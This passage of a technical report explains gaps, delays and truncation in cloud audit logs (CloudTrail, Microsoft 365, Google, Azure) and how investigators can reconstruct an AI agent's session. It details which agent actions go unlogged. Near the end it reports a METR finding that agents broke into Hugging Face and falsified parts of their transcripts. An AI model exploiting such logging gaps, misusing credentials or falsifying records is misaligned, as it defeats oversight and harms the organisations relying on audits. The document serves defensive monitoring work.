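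Many administrators may not have known about the problem, because Microsoft's search screen left out the incomplete records. Those records appeared only in searches run with the `Search-UnifiedAuditLog` command. Complete versions existed in Microsoft's Cloud App Security and in some other companies' products, which did not get the events through the audit log. An administrator who needed the full record of a changed group had to have one of those products already.

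## Actions that are never recorded, or recorded only in part

Microsoft's truncated records still showed that someone had created or changed a group, but many actions leave no record at all. A log's *completeness* is the share of actions that it records and the share of each action's details that it keeps. A log can be incomplete because the customer has not turned on the right logging or lacks the licence for it, because the provider does not log the action or shortens or merges records, or because a fault destroys them. Waiting longer does not fill any of these gaps, though it helps with late events.

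### Logging that is off by default

By default, CloudTrail trails leave out network activity events and Insights events as well as data events. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the customer has to turn on each type, and AWS charges extra for all three.

AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, with no free allowance. Logging an application that reads a billion stored files a month would therefore cost $1,000 a month, plus storage. Logging an agent that reads a few hundred files costs far less than a cent, but the agent often uses the same buckets as much busier programs.

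Suppose an agent makes 504 requests in an account with default settings. It creates a bucket, reads 500 files, uploads a summary, deletes 40 old files with a single bulk request, and changes who may use the bucket.

| What the agent does | Events by default | Events with all S3 data events on |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a bucket | 1 | 1 |
| Reads 500 files | 0 | 500 |
| Uploads a summary | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes 40 files in one request | 0 | 41 |
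| Changes the bucket's access policy | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 544 |

With default settings, the log covers 2 of the 504 requests, or 0.4%. A reader would see that the agent created a bucket and changed its policy, and might take this for routine administration. The customer could notice that 40 files were missing, but CloudTrail would not show who had deleted them or when. If the customer turned on data events at that point, the trail would record only later requests.

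Many customers turn on data events for only some of their resources. In an example in AWS's *Logging data events*, a customer logs all data events for one bucket, so CloudTrail records an upload to that bucket but not an upload to a second one. In another example, the customer logs only write events for files whose names begin with `my-images`. If the customer in the table logged only write events, the log would contain 44 events and none of the 500 reads. That would be enough to investigate the deletions, but it would not show which data the agent had seen.

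Cost can also lead customers to exclude particular calls from their logs. AWS suggests excluding frequent, low-value calls such as `HeadObject`, which a program can use to check a file without downloading it. If an agent checks 300 files this way and then downloads three, a log with that filter shows only the three downloads. An investigator might need the missing checks to understand what the agent was looking for.

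The customer has to select each type of resource separately. Besides stored files, AWS lists calls that run functions in Lambda (its service for running short programs), items in DynamoDB databases, and messages that a program publishes through the notification service SNS. A trail that covers a single Region also misses calls to Lambda functions and DynamoDB tables in other Regions, because those resources belong to a Region. If the trail covers only Ohio, an agent that ran functions in Ohio and Sydney could appear to have worked only in Ohio.

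AWS's list also includes the tools it gives AI agents through AgentCore, the component of its Bedrock AI model service that runs agents. Calls to the web browser, the code interpreter and the agent's memory are data events, each with its own resource type. A customer who logs only S3 data events would see an agent upload a file to S3 but not the calls to the code interpreter that produced it.

Even when a trail records an event, another system may not pass it on. According to AWS's *CloudTrail supported services and integrations*, Amazon Security Lake, which gathers security logs in one place, can collect CloudTrail data events for S3 and Lambda. An analyst who searches Security Lake for AgentCore events could find none even though the trail has recorded them. EventBridge rules also depend on what a trail logs, so if a trail logs data events for one bucket, an alert based on that trail cannot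 react to deletions in another.

Network activity events cover requests that pass through a *VPC endpoint*, a private connection between a customer's own network in AWS and an AWS service. They let the endpoint's owner see calls made through it, including calls from other companies' accounts. In AWS's sample event, the endpoint's policy denies an outside account's request to list encryption keys, and the event records the account's number and the error code `VpceAccessDenied`. These events could help a company whose agent, running inside its network, used credentials from someone else's account. The company must turn them on for each service it wants to cover.

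Google Cloud and Azure have similar defaults. In Google Cloud, customers generally have to turn on Data Access logs, so an agent's change to a bucket's permissions is logged by default, but its reads of the files inside may not be. Azure records the activity log automatically, but customers have to set up the collection of resource logs. Deleting a whole storage account would therefore be logged by default, but deleting files inside it would not.

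Google Workspace events reach Google Cloud only if the customer has turned on data sharing between the two. If an administrator turns it off, Google Cloud receives no new Workspace events but keeps the old ones until they expire. Someone who reads only Google Cloud's copy could mistake the end of data sharing for the end of an agent's activity. They can check the Workspace administrator's console, which has its own logs.

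### Events that depend on the customer's licence

For Microsoft 365, the customer's licence has determined which events it can see. Microsoft sells two levels of its audit product, Audit (Standard) and Audit (Premium). In a security blog post, Microsoft promised standard customers 30 more kinds of event, including these:

| Service | Event | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | `MailItemsAccessed` | Access to the messages in a mailbox |
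| Exchange | `Send` | Sending a message |
| Exchange | `SearchQueryInitiatedExchange` | A search of a mailbox |
| SharePoint | `SearchQueryInitiatedSharePoint` | A search for files or sites |
| Teams | `MessageRead` | Reading a message |

An email agent mainly searches, reads and sends messages. Before the change, a customer with the standard licence would not have had the Exchange events that record these three actions. If the agent had searched a mailbox for "salary", read 300 messages and sent a summary to the wrong person, the audit log would have been little help in finding out which messages it had read.

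Microsoft announced wider access to its logs in July 2023 and began the rollout that September, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* reports that the new events for Standard customers were due in June 2024. The article adds that administrators may have to check their mailboxes' audit settings. A customer with the right licence can therefore still lack an event because of an old setting. Customers can test for this by opening a message and checking that the event appears.

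The licence also affects how long Microsoft keeps events. In October 2023, Microsoft extended the default for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. Premium customers get one year by default and can extend it to ten. If a company discovers in October 2026 that an agent misused a mailbox in February, the events will be gone from a standard log but still in a premium one.

### Actions that the provider does not log

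In the guide for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres for European customers, AWS names only one service that CloudTrail does not support, AWS Import/Export. It also excludes services that are in preview, are not yet generally available or have no public API. Previews are not always excluded, however, because the list of supported services includes Support Recommendations, which AWS marks as a preview.

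Support for a service may cover only some of its actions. CloudTrail has recorded management events from Simple Workflow Service, which coordinates the steps of long-running jobs, since May 2014, but data events only since February 2024. For almost ten years, customers could not log the work that programs did in the service, even though CloudTrail supported it. AWS IoT Greengrass, which runs software on customers' own devices, does not log requests that it refuses for lack of permission, according to AWS. If an agent on such a device repeatedly tried to fetch software that it was not allowed to have, CloudTrail would show none of the attempts.

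#### Gaps in S3's events

Some S3 activity is missing from CloudTrail even when the customer has turned on all data events. S3 also offers *server access logs*, which record requests to a bucket in a different format. The two kinds of log have different gaps, as a comparison in AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* shows:

| Event in S3 | CloudTrail data events | Server access logs |
|---|---|---|
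| S3 moves or deletes files under a lifecycle rule | Not yet | Yes |
| A request has invalid credentials | Not yet | Yes |
| A request goes to the wrong Region and S3 redirects it | No | Yes, but not for newer Regions |
| A VPC endpoint's policy refuses a request | No | No |

A *lifecycle rule* is a standing instruction to S3, such as "delete these files after 30 days". When S3 carries out the rule, nobody sends a deletion request, and CloudTrail records no event for the deleted files. If 200 reports vanish from a bucket on a day when an agent was working there, and CloudTrail contains no deletions, S3 may have deleted them under a rule that an engineer set up months earlier. By default, CloudTrail records the `PutBucketLifecycle` call that sets a rule, so the log may contain evidence of this, but the free event history keeps the call for only 90 days.

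The second row concerns *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request. *Authorisation* determines whether that person or program may do what it asks. CloudTrail records anonymous requests and requests that fail authorisation (with the error `AccessDenied`), but not requests that fail authentication. If an agent finds an old, disabled access key in a file and tries it ten times before using its own valid key, CloudTrail records only the requests made with the valid key. The ten missing failures might be the clearest sign that the agent was trying credentials nobody had given it.

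Server access logs can fill these gaps only if the customer has already enabled them, because S3 does not collect them by default, according to AWS's *Enabling Amazon S3 server access logging*. They also arrive later than CloudTrail's events, typically after a few hours. When a program sends a request to the wrong Region, S3 responds with a redirect. CloudTrail does not record the redirected request, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* notes that server access logs omit these errors for Regions launched after 20 March 2019, so in those Regions the request may appear in neither log. This matters little in practice because the redirected request has no effect, and resending it to the right Region leaves an ordinary record.

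A refusal by a VPC endpoint's policy is more important, since it can show that an agent tried to do something forbidden. Neither the requester nor the bucket's owner receives a record of it in either log. For some services, the endpoint's owner can record such refusals with network activity events, as with the encryption keys.

#### Two gaps that AWS plans to close

AWS plans to add lifecycle and authentication-failure events to CloudTrail from 21 December 2026. AWS says CloudTrail will not deliver these events before then, and will deliver them in near real time afterwards. The notice appears in the edition of the guide for AWS's Chinese Regions, so the date may not apply elsewhere.

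The change will help only some customers, because CloudTrail will send the new events to trails that already log S3 data events, and an account with default settings will still lack them. AWS will charge its usual rate for data events and tells customers how to avoid this by excluding the new events in advance. From January 2027, a trail with no failed authentications could therefore mean that none occurred or that the customer excluded them to save money. Trails will also still lack any such events from before the change, so if someone compares an agent's activity in November and January, the first failed login in the log may not be the first that occurred.

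#### Public files in Google Cloud

According to Google Cloud, its Data Access logs, even after a customer turns them on, do not record access to data that the customer has shared with all users or with all signed-in users, or that anyone can reach without signing in. If an agent reads 20 files and five of them are public, the log may show only 15 reads.

Omitting reads of public files from the Data Access logs makes sense for a public website, where the identity of each reader matters little. But if someone makes a file public by mistake, the customer would want to know who read it while it was exposed, and the logs would not show this. The Admin Activity log could still show when someone changed the permissions, and therefore how long the file was exposed.

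### Records that are shortened

An event can reach the log without the details that an investigator needs. CloudTrail limits the size of several fields, and what happens above the limit depends on the field. These are the limits for events in trails, according to AWS:

| Field | Limit | What CloudTrail does above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request parameters | 100 KB | Omits the contents |
| Response elements | 100 KB | Omits the contents |
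| Details of events that a service generates itself | 100 KB | Omits the contents |
| Additional event data | 28 KB | Omits the contents |
| User agent, error code, error message, request ID | 1 KB each | Cuts off the end |

For the first four rows, a small difference in size can decide whether the event contains all of the content or none of it. If an agent sends a 99 KB configuration file as a request parameter, the event contains the whole file. If the file is 101 KB, the event still shows the call, the time and the credentials, but none of the configuration. An investigator would then have to examine the resource itself, which someone may have changed since.

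The 1 KB limits matter less. For example, the user agent, which identifies the program that sent the request, is 150 characters long in AWS's sample record for starting a trail. It could be almost seven times as long before CloudTrail truncated it. CloudTrail is more likely to truncate a long error message.

Customers who already use CloudTrail Lake can raise the maximum size of an event from 256 KB to 1 MB. CloudTrail then shortens a field only if the whole event exceeds 1 MB and the field is over its own limit. It starts with less important fields, such as annotations, and leaves the request parameters and error message until last. If the event is still too large, AWS says an error will occur but does not explain what happens to the event.

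#### What a read event leaves out

CloudTrail also omits the responses to read-only calls, whatever their size. An investigator who wants to know which users an agent listed can repeat the request, but the list may have changed by then.

For a downloaded file, CloudTrail stores the file's name but not its contents. AWS says that events for some operations can also include the number of bytes S3 sent, which can help establish how much of a file an agent read. If the agent opened a 12 MB customer list, 12 MB sent means it probably received the whole list, while 50 KB means it received a small part.

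AWS notes beside one of its sample queries that the number of bytes transferred in comes back as zero for uploads. If an agent uploaded 50 GB to another company's bucket, that query would show 0 GB uploaded, although the log would still show the number of uploads and the file names.

#### Values that AWS hides or sends to only one account

AWS deliberately removes some values from CloudTrail events. In its sample event for a message published through SNS, the message's text, subject and attributes all read `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS`. The event still includes the sender, time, topic and message identifier. Hiding the content protects private information from people who read the log, but a company cannot tell from CloudTrail whether an agent sent a harmless status report or a list of passwords. It would have to get the text from the recipients or from the agent's own log.

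Another sample event shows an application requesting temporary credentials from Cognito, AWS's service for signing in users of apps and websites. The user type is `Unknown`, and CloudTrail has hidden the login token. The event includes the ID of the access key that Cognito issued. A reader can search for later requests made with that key, but needs information from Cognito to identify the user.

When an action involves two AWS accounts, they may receive different versions of the same event. Suppose a contractor's agent, working in the contractor's account, gives an outsider access to a file in a client's bucket and identifies the outsider by email address. According to AWS, the contractor's event includes the email address, but the client's event shows only that someone made a call to change the file's permissions. The client therefore needs the contractor's log to learn who received access.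 For some refused requests, CloudTrail also removes details from the requester's event or sends the requester no event.

Customers can add resource tags to the events in a CloudTrail Lake store to make events involving sensitive data easier to find, but AWS notes that events about deleted resources do not contain the resource's tags. If a company tags a bucket "confidential" and an agent deletes it, an alert that looks for the tag could miss the deletion. It is safer to find deletions by the name of the API call and then check the bucket names against a separate list of confidential buckets.

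### Records that combine many actions

Until June 2025, CloudTrail recorded a bulk deletion in S3 as a single event. The event showed who sent the `DeleteObjects` request and which bucket it concerned, but not which objects it included or whether S3 deleted them (AWS, 2025). This also affected people deleting objects in the S3 console, which uses the same request by default. Customers who log data events now also get an event for each deleted object, unless they choose to exclude these events.

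The change makes older and newer logs hard to compare. Suppose an agent sent ten bulk requests in May 2025, each deleting 40 files, and did the same in July. The agent would have deleted 400 files each time, but the May log would contain 10 deletion events and the July log 410. Someone who counted events could conclude that the agent had deleted 41 times as many files in July. To find out which files were deleted in May, the customer would need another source, such as a list of the bucket's contents from before the session.

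In November 2025, AWS added *aggregated events*, an option that combines data events on resources such as S3 buckets and Lambda functions into five-minute summaries (AWS, 2025). The summaries show trends such as how often programs access a resource. AWS charges extra for them and intends them for security staff who would otherwise have to process thousands of events a minute.

Summaries work well for spotting an unusual burst of activity but badly for reconstructing a session. Suppose an agent spends 45 seconds reading 600 files and then deleting 200 of them. Both steps will usually fall within the same five-minute summary. That summary could show a sharp rise in reads and deletions, but not that the agent read a particular file before deleting it. Customers who want to examine agents' work therefore need the individual events as well.

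The detail lost by merging events matters more in investigations of agents than of people. An investigator can ask a person who opened six files in five minutes about them, and the person may remember. An agent can open hundreds of files in that time, and if it keeps no log of its own, the provider's individual events may be the only list of them.

### Events lost through faults

Sometimes an event never arrives even though the provider supports logging the action and the customer has turned on the right logging. Google warns Workspace customers that events might not be reported in rare cases. It gives no rate, so customers cannot tell from the warning how often events go missing.

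Even a low rate of missing events would affect a large company. If Google failed to report one event in 10,000, a company with a million events a day would lose 100 a day, and an agent session with 200 events would have about a 2% chance of missing at least one. These rates are invented, and real losses, like long delays, may come in groups, in which case most sessions would lose nothing and a few would lose many events.

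An outage can also prevent a service from sending its events to CloudTrail, and AWS has a `SERVICE_OUTAGE` reason for this case. Such faults do occur, as when Microsoft lost security logs in September 2024. If a customer investigates an agent's activity during a known fault, an empty search for that period is not evidence that the agent did or did not act.

A customer may also suspect that someone deleted the events. In Google Workspace this is unlikely, because administrators, including an agent using an administrator's account, cannot delete log events or change how long Google keeps them. A copy in the customer's own log system lacks that protection unless the customer adds it.

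Events also disappear when their retention period ends. Google keeps most Workspace log events, including Gmail's, for six months, but its email log search goes back only 30 days. If an agent sent a suspicious email in August and the company investigates in October, the email log search won't show it, but the Gmail log events may.

### How much an empty search proves

How strongly an empty search suggests that an action did not happen depends on how likely the log was to show the action if it had happened. Call that chance p, and call q the chance, judged before the search, that the action took place. If the log never contains false records, then after an empty search the chance that the action took place is:

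```
q(1 - p) / (1 - pq)
```

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an agent read a particular file in S3. The table gives the chance that it did, after a search that finds nothing:

| Chance that the log would show a read (p) | If the chance before the search was 50% | If the chance before the search was 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, because data events are off | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
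| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

When data events are off, an empty search gives the investigator no evidence about whether the agent read the file. The middle row shows why even a fairly complete log may not settle the question. If the agent's report quotes figures from the file, the investigator already has strong reason to think the agent read it, so an empty search in a log that catches 90% of reads still leaves an almost one-in-two chance that it did.

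Many missing events are often little better evidence than one that the actions didn't happen, because missing events often have a single cause. Suppose an agent deleted 40 files from a bucket with separate requests. If CloudTrail recorded each deletion independently with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of all 40 events being missing would be practically zero. But if the customer had not turned on data events for that bucket, all 40 would be missing together. The chance that all 40 are missing therefore depends mainly on whether the trail was recording such events that day.

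The investigator can often check when someone turned on data events for the bucket, because CloudTrail logs all calls to its own interface, including those that create a trail or start its logging. It records these calls by default, as management events. If someone turned on data events only after the agent had finished, the investigator cannot tell from the empty search whether the agent deleted the files.

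## Reconstructing an agent session from late and incomplete records

An investigator who needs to know what an agent did often has to start before every event has arrived. An empty log does not tell them whether an event is late or will never come. They can still work in stages, as long as each version of the account names the logs that may be incomplete. The steps are:

1. List the credentials that the agent could use, the services that those credentials reach, and the log that covers each service. Check whether the customer had turned on the right logging before the session began.
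2. Read each log for the whole session, plus a margin on both sides.
3. Read the same period again later, to pick up events that have arrived since.
4. Remove copies of events, but keep revised versions.
5. Sort the events by event time, and mark those whose order the times cannot settle.
6. Set a *watermark* for each log. This is a chosen time up to which the reader treats the events received as complete.
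7. Mark the account as provisional until every watermark has passed the end of the session, and as settled after that.
8. If a late event arrives, add it, mark the account as provisional again and tell anyone who acted on the earlier version.

Mistakes in the first step are the hardest to notice later. If nobody lists SharePoint among the services the agent could reach, rereading the other logs will not add its events to the reconstruction.

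### Reading past periods again

Every five minutes, Secureworks' collector for the Azure activity log sends several requests in parallel, each for a different past period. Secureworks gives example lookbacks of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 240 minutes, but not the length of each period. If each period is five minutes long, the collector requests the period containing any given event ten times, the last time about four hours after the event.

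On that assumption, these are the waits for events that appear late in Microsoft's log:

| Event appears in the log after | Collector finds it after | Wait added by the collector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 to 25 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 60 to 65 minutes | 15 to 20 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 120 to 125 minutes | 20 to 25 minutes |
| 150 minutes | 240 to 245 minutes | 90 to 95 minutes |
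| 300 minutes | Never, unless someone searches again | No limit |

The readings are close together for the first half hour, which covers the delivery delay of 3 to 20 minutes that Microsoft documents for this log. The later, sparser readings are meant to catch late events and corrections. Ten requests every five minutes come to 2,880 a day for each Azure subscription, and most return only events the collector already has.

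Microsoft limits how many requests a program can send, so a collector cannot read everything continuously. Secureworks' older collector for Entra ID sign-ins used one application for many customers, which led to tighter limits. It polled every 10 minutes in two streams, one about 10 minutes behind and the other about 250 minutes behind. A sign-in that appeared in the log after 30 minutes could wait more than three and a half hours for the second stream. In the newer version, each customer registers its own application, and the collector polls every minute, with streams up to 50 minutes behind and slower ones that go back several hours.

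Re-reading also brings in records that Microsoft has changed. For Entra ID's risk detections, which flag suspicious sign-ins, the collector queries records by last update time but takes the event time from the original activity. If Microsoft flags a 14:05 sign-in and updates the record at 18:00, the collector receives it again after 18:00, still with an event time of 14:05. The record looks four hours late, although an earlier version may have arrived promptly. Secureworks advises comparing the activity and update times in the original record to tell an updated record from a late one.

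A collector should discard exact copies of a record, keep each revision, and save the time it first received the record. Otherwise the customer will overestimate Microsoft's delivery delay and set longer waits than necessary.

### Setting the watermark

The simplest watermark allows a fixed time for late events to arrive:

```
watermark of a log = time of its last successful reading − allowance for that log

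the session is settled when every log's watermark ≥ the end of the session
```

If the collector last read CloudTrail at 14:30 and the allowance is 15 minutes, the watermark is 14:15. The watermark is based on the last successful reading, not the current time, because a collector can fail unnoticed. If the collector stopped at 14:10, the watermark would stay at 13:55. A watermark based on the current time would reach 15:45 by 16:00, even though the collector had read no events since 14:10.

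The newest event in the log is a poor basis for a watermark, because newer events can arrive before older ones, as they did in the CloudTrail backlog of August 2022. Each log also needs its own watermark, because the arrival of Google's events doesn't show that Microsoft's have arrived.

Choosing the allowance means deciding how many late events to accept. The expected number of events that arrive after the watermark has passed them is the session's event count multiplied by the share of events that take longer than the allowance to arrive. Few providers publish that share, so customers have to estimate it from their own logs. Two watermarks can be useful, one with a short allowance for deciding whether to suspend an agent and one with a long allowance for the written account of what it did.

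A settled account can still turn out to be wrong, because AWS keeps trying to deliver files to an unreachable bucket for 30 days. The customer can catch such cases with little computation by running a rule on each newly stored event that checks whether its event time and credentials match a settled session. The rule needs the original event time, so it could miss a very late Azure event, because Azure Monitor replaces event times that are more than two days old on arrival.

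When the rule finds a match, the investigator should save the old version of the reconstruction with its date. If version 1 listed 20 deleted files and version 2 lists 21, an engineer who restored the files listed in version 1 has one left to restore.

### A session in AWS, SharePoint and Google Drive

In this invented example, an employee approves an agent at 14:00, and Google issues it an OAuth token for the employee's Drive. The agent also has credentials for AWS and SharePoint. It stops at 14:20, after sending 600 requests to S3, deleting 40 SharePoint files and creating 20 Drive files. The CloudTrail trail records all S3 data events. Counting the approval, the logs should eventually contain 661 events.

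This is what a reader can typically see, going by the documented and measured delays:

| Log | 14:30 | 16:00 | 16:30 | 14:30 the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail: 600 S3 requests | All, apart from rare late events | Same | Same | All, unless an event is more than a day late |
| Drive log: 20 new files | All | All | All | All |
| Unified audit log: 40 SharePoint deletions | None | All | All | All |
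| Google's token log: the approval | Not yet | Due about now | Present | Present |
| Typical total | 620 of 661 | 660 or 661 | 661 | 661 |

At 14:30 the reader has 94% of the events but no sign that the agent used SharePoint. The Drive files appear under the employee's account, and the event that would link them to a newly approved application is still missing. A high overall percentage therefore gives little assurance, because all the events from a slow log are missing together.

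The "typical" times in the table are also quite uncertain, because Microsoft does not define the word and Google lists two different lags that could apply to the approval. They cover only the delay until publication, so a search at 14:30 might miss some of the AWS events because the customer's log system is still indexing them.

To set the watermarks, the investigator might allow 15 minutes for CloudTrail and Drive. Neither provider gives a maximum for the two slow logs, so the investigator could use Secureworks' longest Azure lookback, 240 minutes, for both. That figure was not chosen for SharePoint or Google, but it is more than two and a half times Microsoft's upper typical value.

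| Log | Allowance | Watermark at 14:30 | Watermark at 16:30 | Settled at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail | 15 minutes | 14:15 | 16:15 | 14:35 |
| Drive log | 15 minutes | 14:15 | 16:15 | 14:35 |
| Unified audit log | 240 minutes | 10:30 | 12:30 | 18:20 |
| Token log | 240 minutes | 10:30 | 12:30 | 18:20 |

Every event has typically arrived by 16:30, but the account stays provisional until 18:20, four hours after the agent stopped. At 16:30 the investigator has records of 40 SharePoint deletions but cannot know whether more will arrive. Waiting until 18:20 makes it less likely that any are still missing.

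The next-day check is for the rarest cases. A CloudTrail event from 14:20 that took as long as the slowest one Cox found, just over 16 hours, would arrive shortly after 06:20 the next morning.

### The risk of stopping early

Someone who closes the account at 14:30 accepts a risk that Cox's figures help to estimate. He found that fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes to reach S3. If each event is late independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n events is late is:

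```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p = 1/3,000, the chance grows quickly with the length of the session:

| Events in the session | Chance that at least one takes over 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 200 | 6% |
| 600 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 63% |

For the 600 S3 events in the example, 18% is probably too high even if the delays are independent. Cox's rate is an upper bound, and by 14:30 all but the agent's last requests are more than ten minutes old. The event for a request made at 14:00 has had half an hour to arrive.

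The assumption that events are late independently is the weaker one, because CloudTrail delivers events in shared files. Under Cox's buffer model, 600 requests spread evenly over 20 minutes would fill about four files of 150 events each. If whole files are late together, and 1 file in 3,000 is late, the session has only about a 0.13% chance of having a late file, but a late file would leave 150 events missing. The expected number of late events is 0.2 whether events are late independently or by file. Cox's published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth. Customers can find out by checking in their own logs whether events that share a file with a very late event are also late.

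A missing log file is easier to spot than a single missing event. If an agent sends a request every two seconds and then appears to do nothing from 14:05 to 14:10, a file is probably missing. One missing event among 600 leaves no visible gap, but it may be the request that made a bucket public.

### Matching request IDs

Waiting gives late events time to arrive, but it doesn't help with missing ones. The best way to find missing events is to compare the audit log with a separate list of the agent's calls. The program that runs the agent can produce it by saving the request ID that AWS returns with each response.

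According to AWS, the `responseElements` field can contain two identifiers, `x-amz-request-id` and `x-amz-id-2`, with the same values that the service returned to the caller. CloudTrail leaves this field empty for read-only calls, so the reader has to use the `requestID` field for those. Some events also lack `requestID`, and for those the reader can compare the time, action and resource.

| Agent's call log | Audit log | Possible explanations |
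|---|---|---|
| Has the request ID | Has the same ID and matching details | CloudTrail recorded the call |
| Has the request ID | Has no such ID | The event is late, the trail's settings exclude it, AWS does not log the action, or a fault destroyed the event |
| Has no such ID | Has the request ID | Another program used the same credentials, an AWS service made the call for the agent, the program retried automatically, or the call log is incomplete |
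| Has the call but no ID | Has an unmatched event with similar details | The connection broke before the response arrived |
| Has the request ID | Has the same ID but different details | One of the logs is wrong, or someone has changed the call log |

Calls that appear only in the agent's log often share a feature that identifies the cause. CloudTrail delivers only events that match the trail's settings, so if every read is missing and every deletion is present, the trail probably records only write events. If all the missing calls concern one bucket, the settings may exclude that bucket. If they all come from the same five minutes, a file is probably late. A few scattered missing calls may be late or lost, and repeating the test after the watermark has passed and again the next day can help narrow this down.

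An event that appears only in the audit log may not be the agent's own action. When an AWS service acts for a caller, the `invokedBy` field names the service. A source IP address other than the agent's suggests that another program was using the agent's credentials. These checks matter in the many organisations where agents share accounts with people or scripts, because a reader could otherwise blame the agent for a colleague's deletion.

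The test measures completeness as the share of calls in the agent's log that have a matching audit event. If 588 of 600 calls have one, the audit log covers 98% of the calls. The test counts calls rather than events because one bulk deletion of 40 files can produce 41 events.

If the two logs miss actions independently, the reader can estimate how many actions are missing from both, the way biologists estimate an animal population from two counts. The estimate is the number of actions found only in one log times the number found only in the other, divided by the number found in both. With 12 actions only in the call log, 6 only in the audit log and 588 in both, it is 12 × 6 ÷ 588, or about 0.1. The estimate is far too low if one cause makes both logs miss the same actions. For example, the agent might start a separate program whose calls are missing from the call log, and that program might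 read files in a bucket for which data events are off, so the audit log would miss the reads too.

The comparison also depends on an accurate call log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, that its data lacked a small fraction of the activity, and that some timestamps had been reconstructed. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. Either way, an agent's own account of its calls is weaker evidence than a log that a separate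 program writes where the agent cannot reach it.

Without a shared identifier, a reader can match SharePoint and Drive records by account, file name, action and time. The result is less certain than for AWS, because two deletions of the same file name a second apart may be indistinguishable.

### What CloudTrail's integrity files show

CloudTrail can also produce files that help a reader check whether someone has tampered with the log, but these files don't prove that the log is complete.

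According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers once the customer turns on validation. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. Every hour, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes. It signs the digest with a private key, and the customer can check the signature with the matching public key. The customer can then detect an edited log file because its hash no longer matches the digest, and a deleted one because the digest still lists it.

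Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, so a reader who works backwards through the chain will notice a missing digest.

None of this covers calls that never reached a log file. If data events had been off in the worked example, CloudTrail would have written no events for the 600 S3 requests, and every digest could still have passed validation. AWS says validation lets a customer assert that CloudTrail delivered no log files in a given period, and CloudTrail delivers an empty digest for an hour without API activity. An empty digest is good evidence that nobody removed log files from that hour, but the agent could still have read files in calls that CloudTrail didn't log.

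Timing also limits the check. A digest covers the files delivered during its hour, whatever the times of the events inside them. If that hour ends at 15:01, as in AWS's sample, the digest lists the files for a session from 14:00 to 14:20, so an investigator cannot validate them at 14:30. If an event from that session arrives 16 hours late, its file will appear in a digest from the next day. When processing delays keep log files out of the original digest, CloudTrail delivers another whose name ends in `_backfill`.

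AWS's sample digest shows only the format. It cannot be used to work out delivery delays, because the name of its one log file is stamped 14:45 but the file contains an event from 14:52.

According to AWS, the `validate-logs` command checks only the log files in a bucket that are listed in digests. Loading the whole bucket into a log system could therefore bring in unchecked files. It is safer to load only the listed files and set the others aside until a backfill digest lists them. The command also works only on files in the location where CloudTrail originally delivered them, so customers who analyse copies elsewhere have to write their own check.

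A break in the digest chain can have an innocent cause. CloudTrail creates no digests for log files that it delivers while validation is off, and the first digest after validation restarts doesn't refer to an earlier one. In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January, which leaves eight days of files without digests. After a fault with the bucket, CloudTrail may deliver the missing digests out of order, so the chain can look broken until the last one arrives. The customer can check for delivery errors with the `get-trail-status` command before suspecting deletion.

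### An automated reconstruction

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, preprint, July 2026) tests how quickly software can reconstruct a session from CloudTrail. The decoy was an S3 bucket of invented files, such as a list of API keys, that no legitimate program had a reason to open. EventBridge passed CloudTrail's data events for the bucket to a program that grouped them into sessions. A language-model agent then looked up further details, such as who owned the credentials, and wrote a report.

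Two events belong to the same session if they have the same source IP address, access key, principal (the identity that AWS recorded) and bucket, and no gap between consecutive events is longer than 15 minutes. The researchers chose only fields that AWS determines, because a caller can choose its user agent and the names of the files it requests, and could use them to control how its activity is divided into sessions.

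Scripts then ran ten scenarios, covering listing the bucket, downloading one or several files, a refused request, a download followed by a deletion, and a listing followed 20 minutes later by a download. Four scenarios repeated others through AWS's programming library. The researchers compared each report with the script. To pass, a report had to include every call in the right order, identify the caller, name every file and make no claim that the evidence did not support.

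Nine reports met all the requirements, and the one on the 20-minute gap met only some. No report contained an unsupported claim. The researchers attribute this partly to leaving missing details out of the model's instructions, because a model given a template with an empty field tends to make up a value for it. They did not test that explanation. In a provisional account, leaving a blank for an event that has not arrived is still better than guessing.

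The whole process took four to five minutes from the first CloudTrail event to the report:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| CloudTrail passes on the event | About 25 seconds |
| The program waits for the session to end | 180 seconds |
| The agent looks up further details | 35 seconds |
| The agent writes the report | 60 seconds |

The 25 seconds is much shorter than the average of two and a half minutes that Cox measured for delivery to S3. The preprint's measurement is useful because the events went through EventBridge, for which AWS's FAQ gives no separate figure. But it comes from one Region and one configuration, and the authors warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

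The second row does not fit the rest of the preprint. If the program closes a session only after 15 minutes without events, it cannot close one after 180 seconds. With the 15-minute threshold, the four steps would take about 17 minutes, well over the ten-minute goal. The authors may have used a shorter threshold when they measured the time, but then any pause of more than three minutes would have split a session.

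A 20-minute pause after the listing exceeded the program's threshold, so the program closed the session and treated the later download as a separate incident. According to the authors, the agent described both halves correctly but did not connect them. Agents can easily pause for that long, for instance while they wait for a person to approve the next step. A longer threshold would still split sessions with longer pauses, and it would delay every report. The authors propose looking for earlier sessions with the same principal or access key and joining those that seem to belong together, but they have not built this. Like the step of reopening an account, this would let the first report appear quickly and be corrected later.

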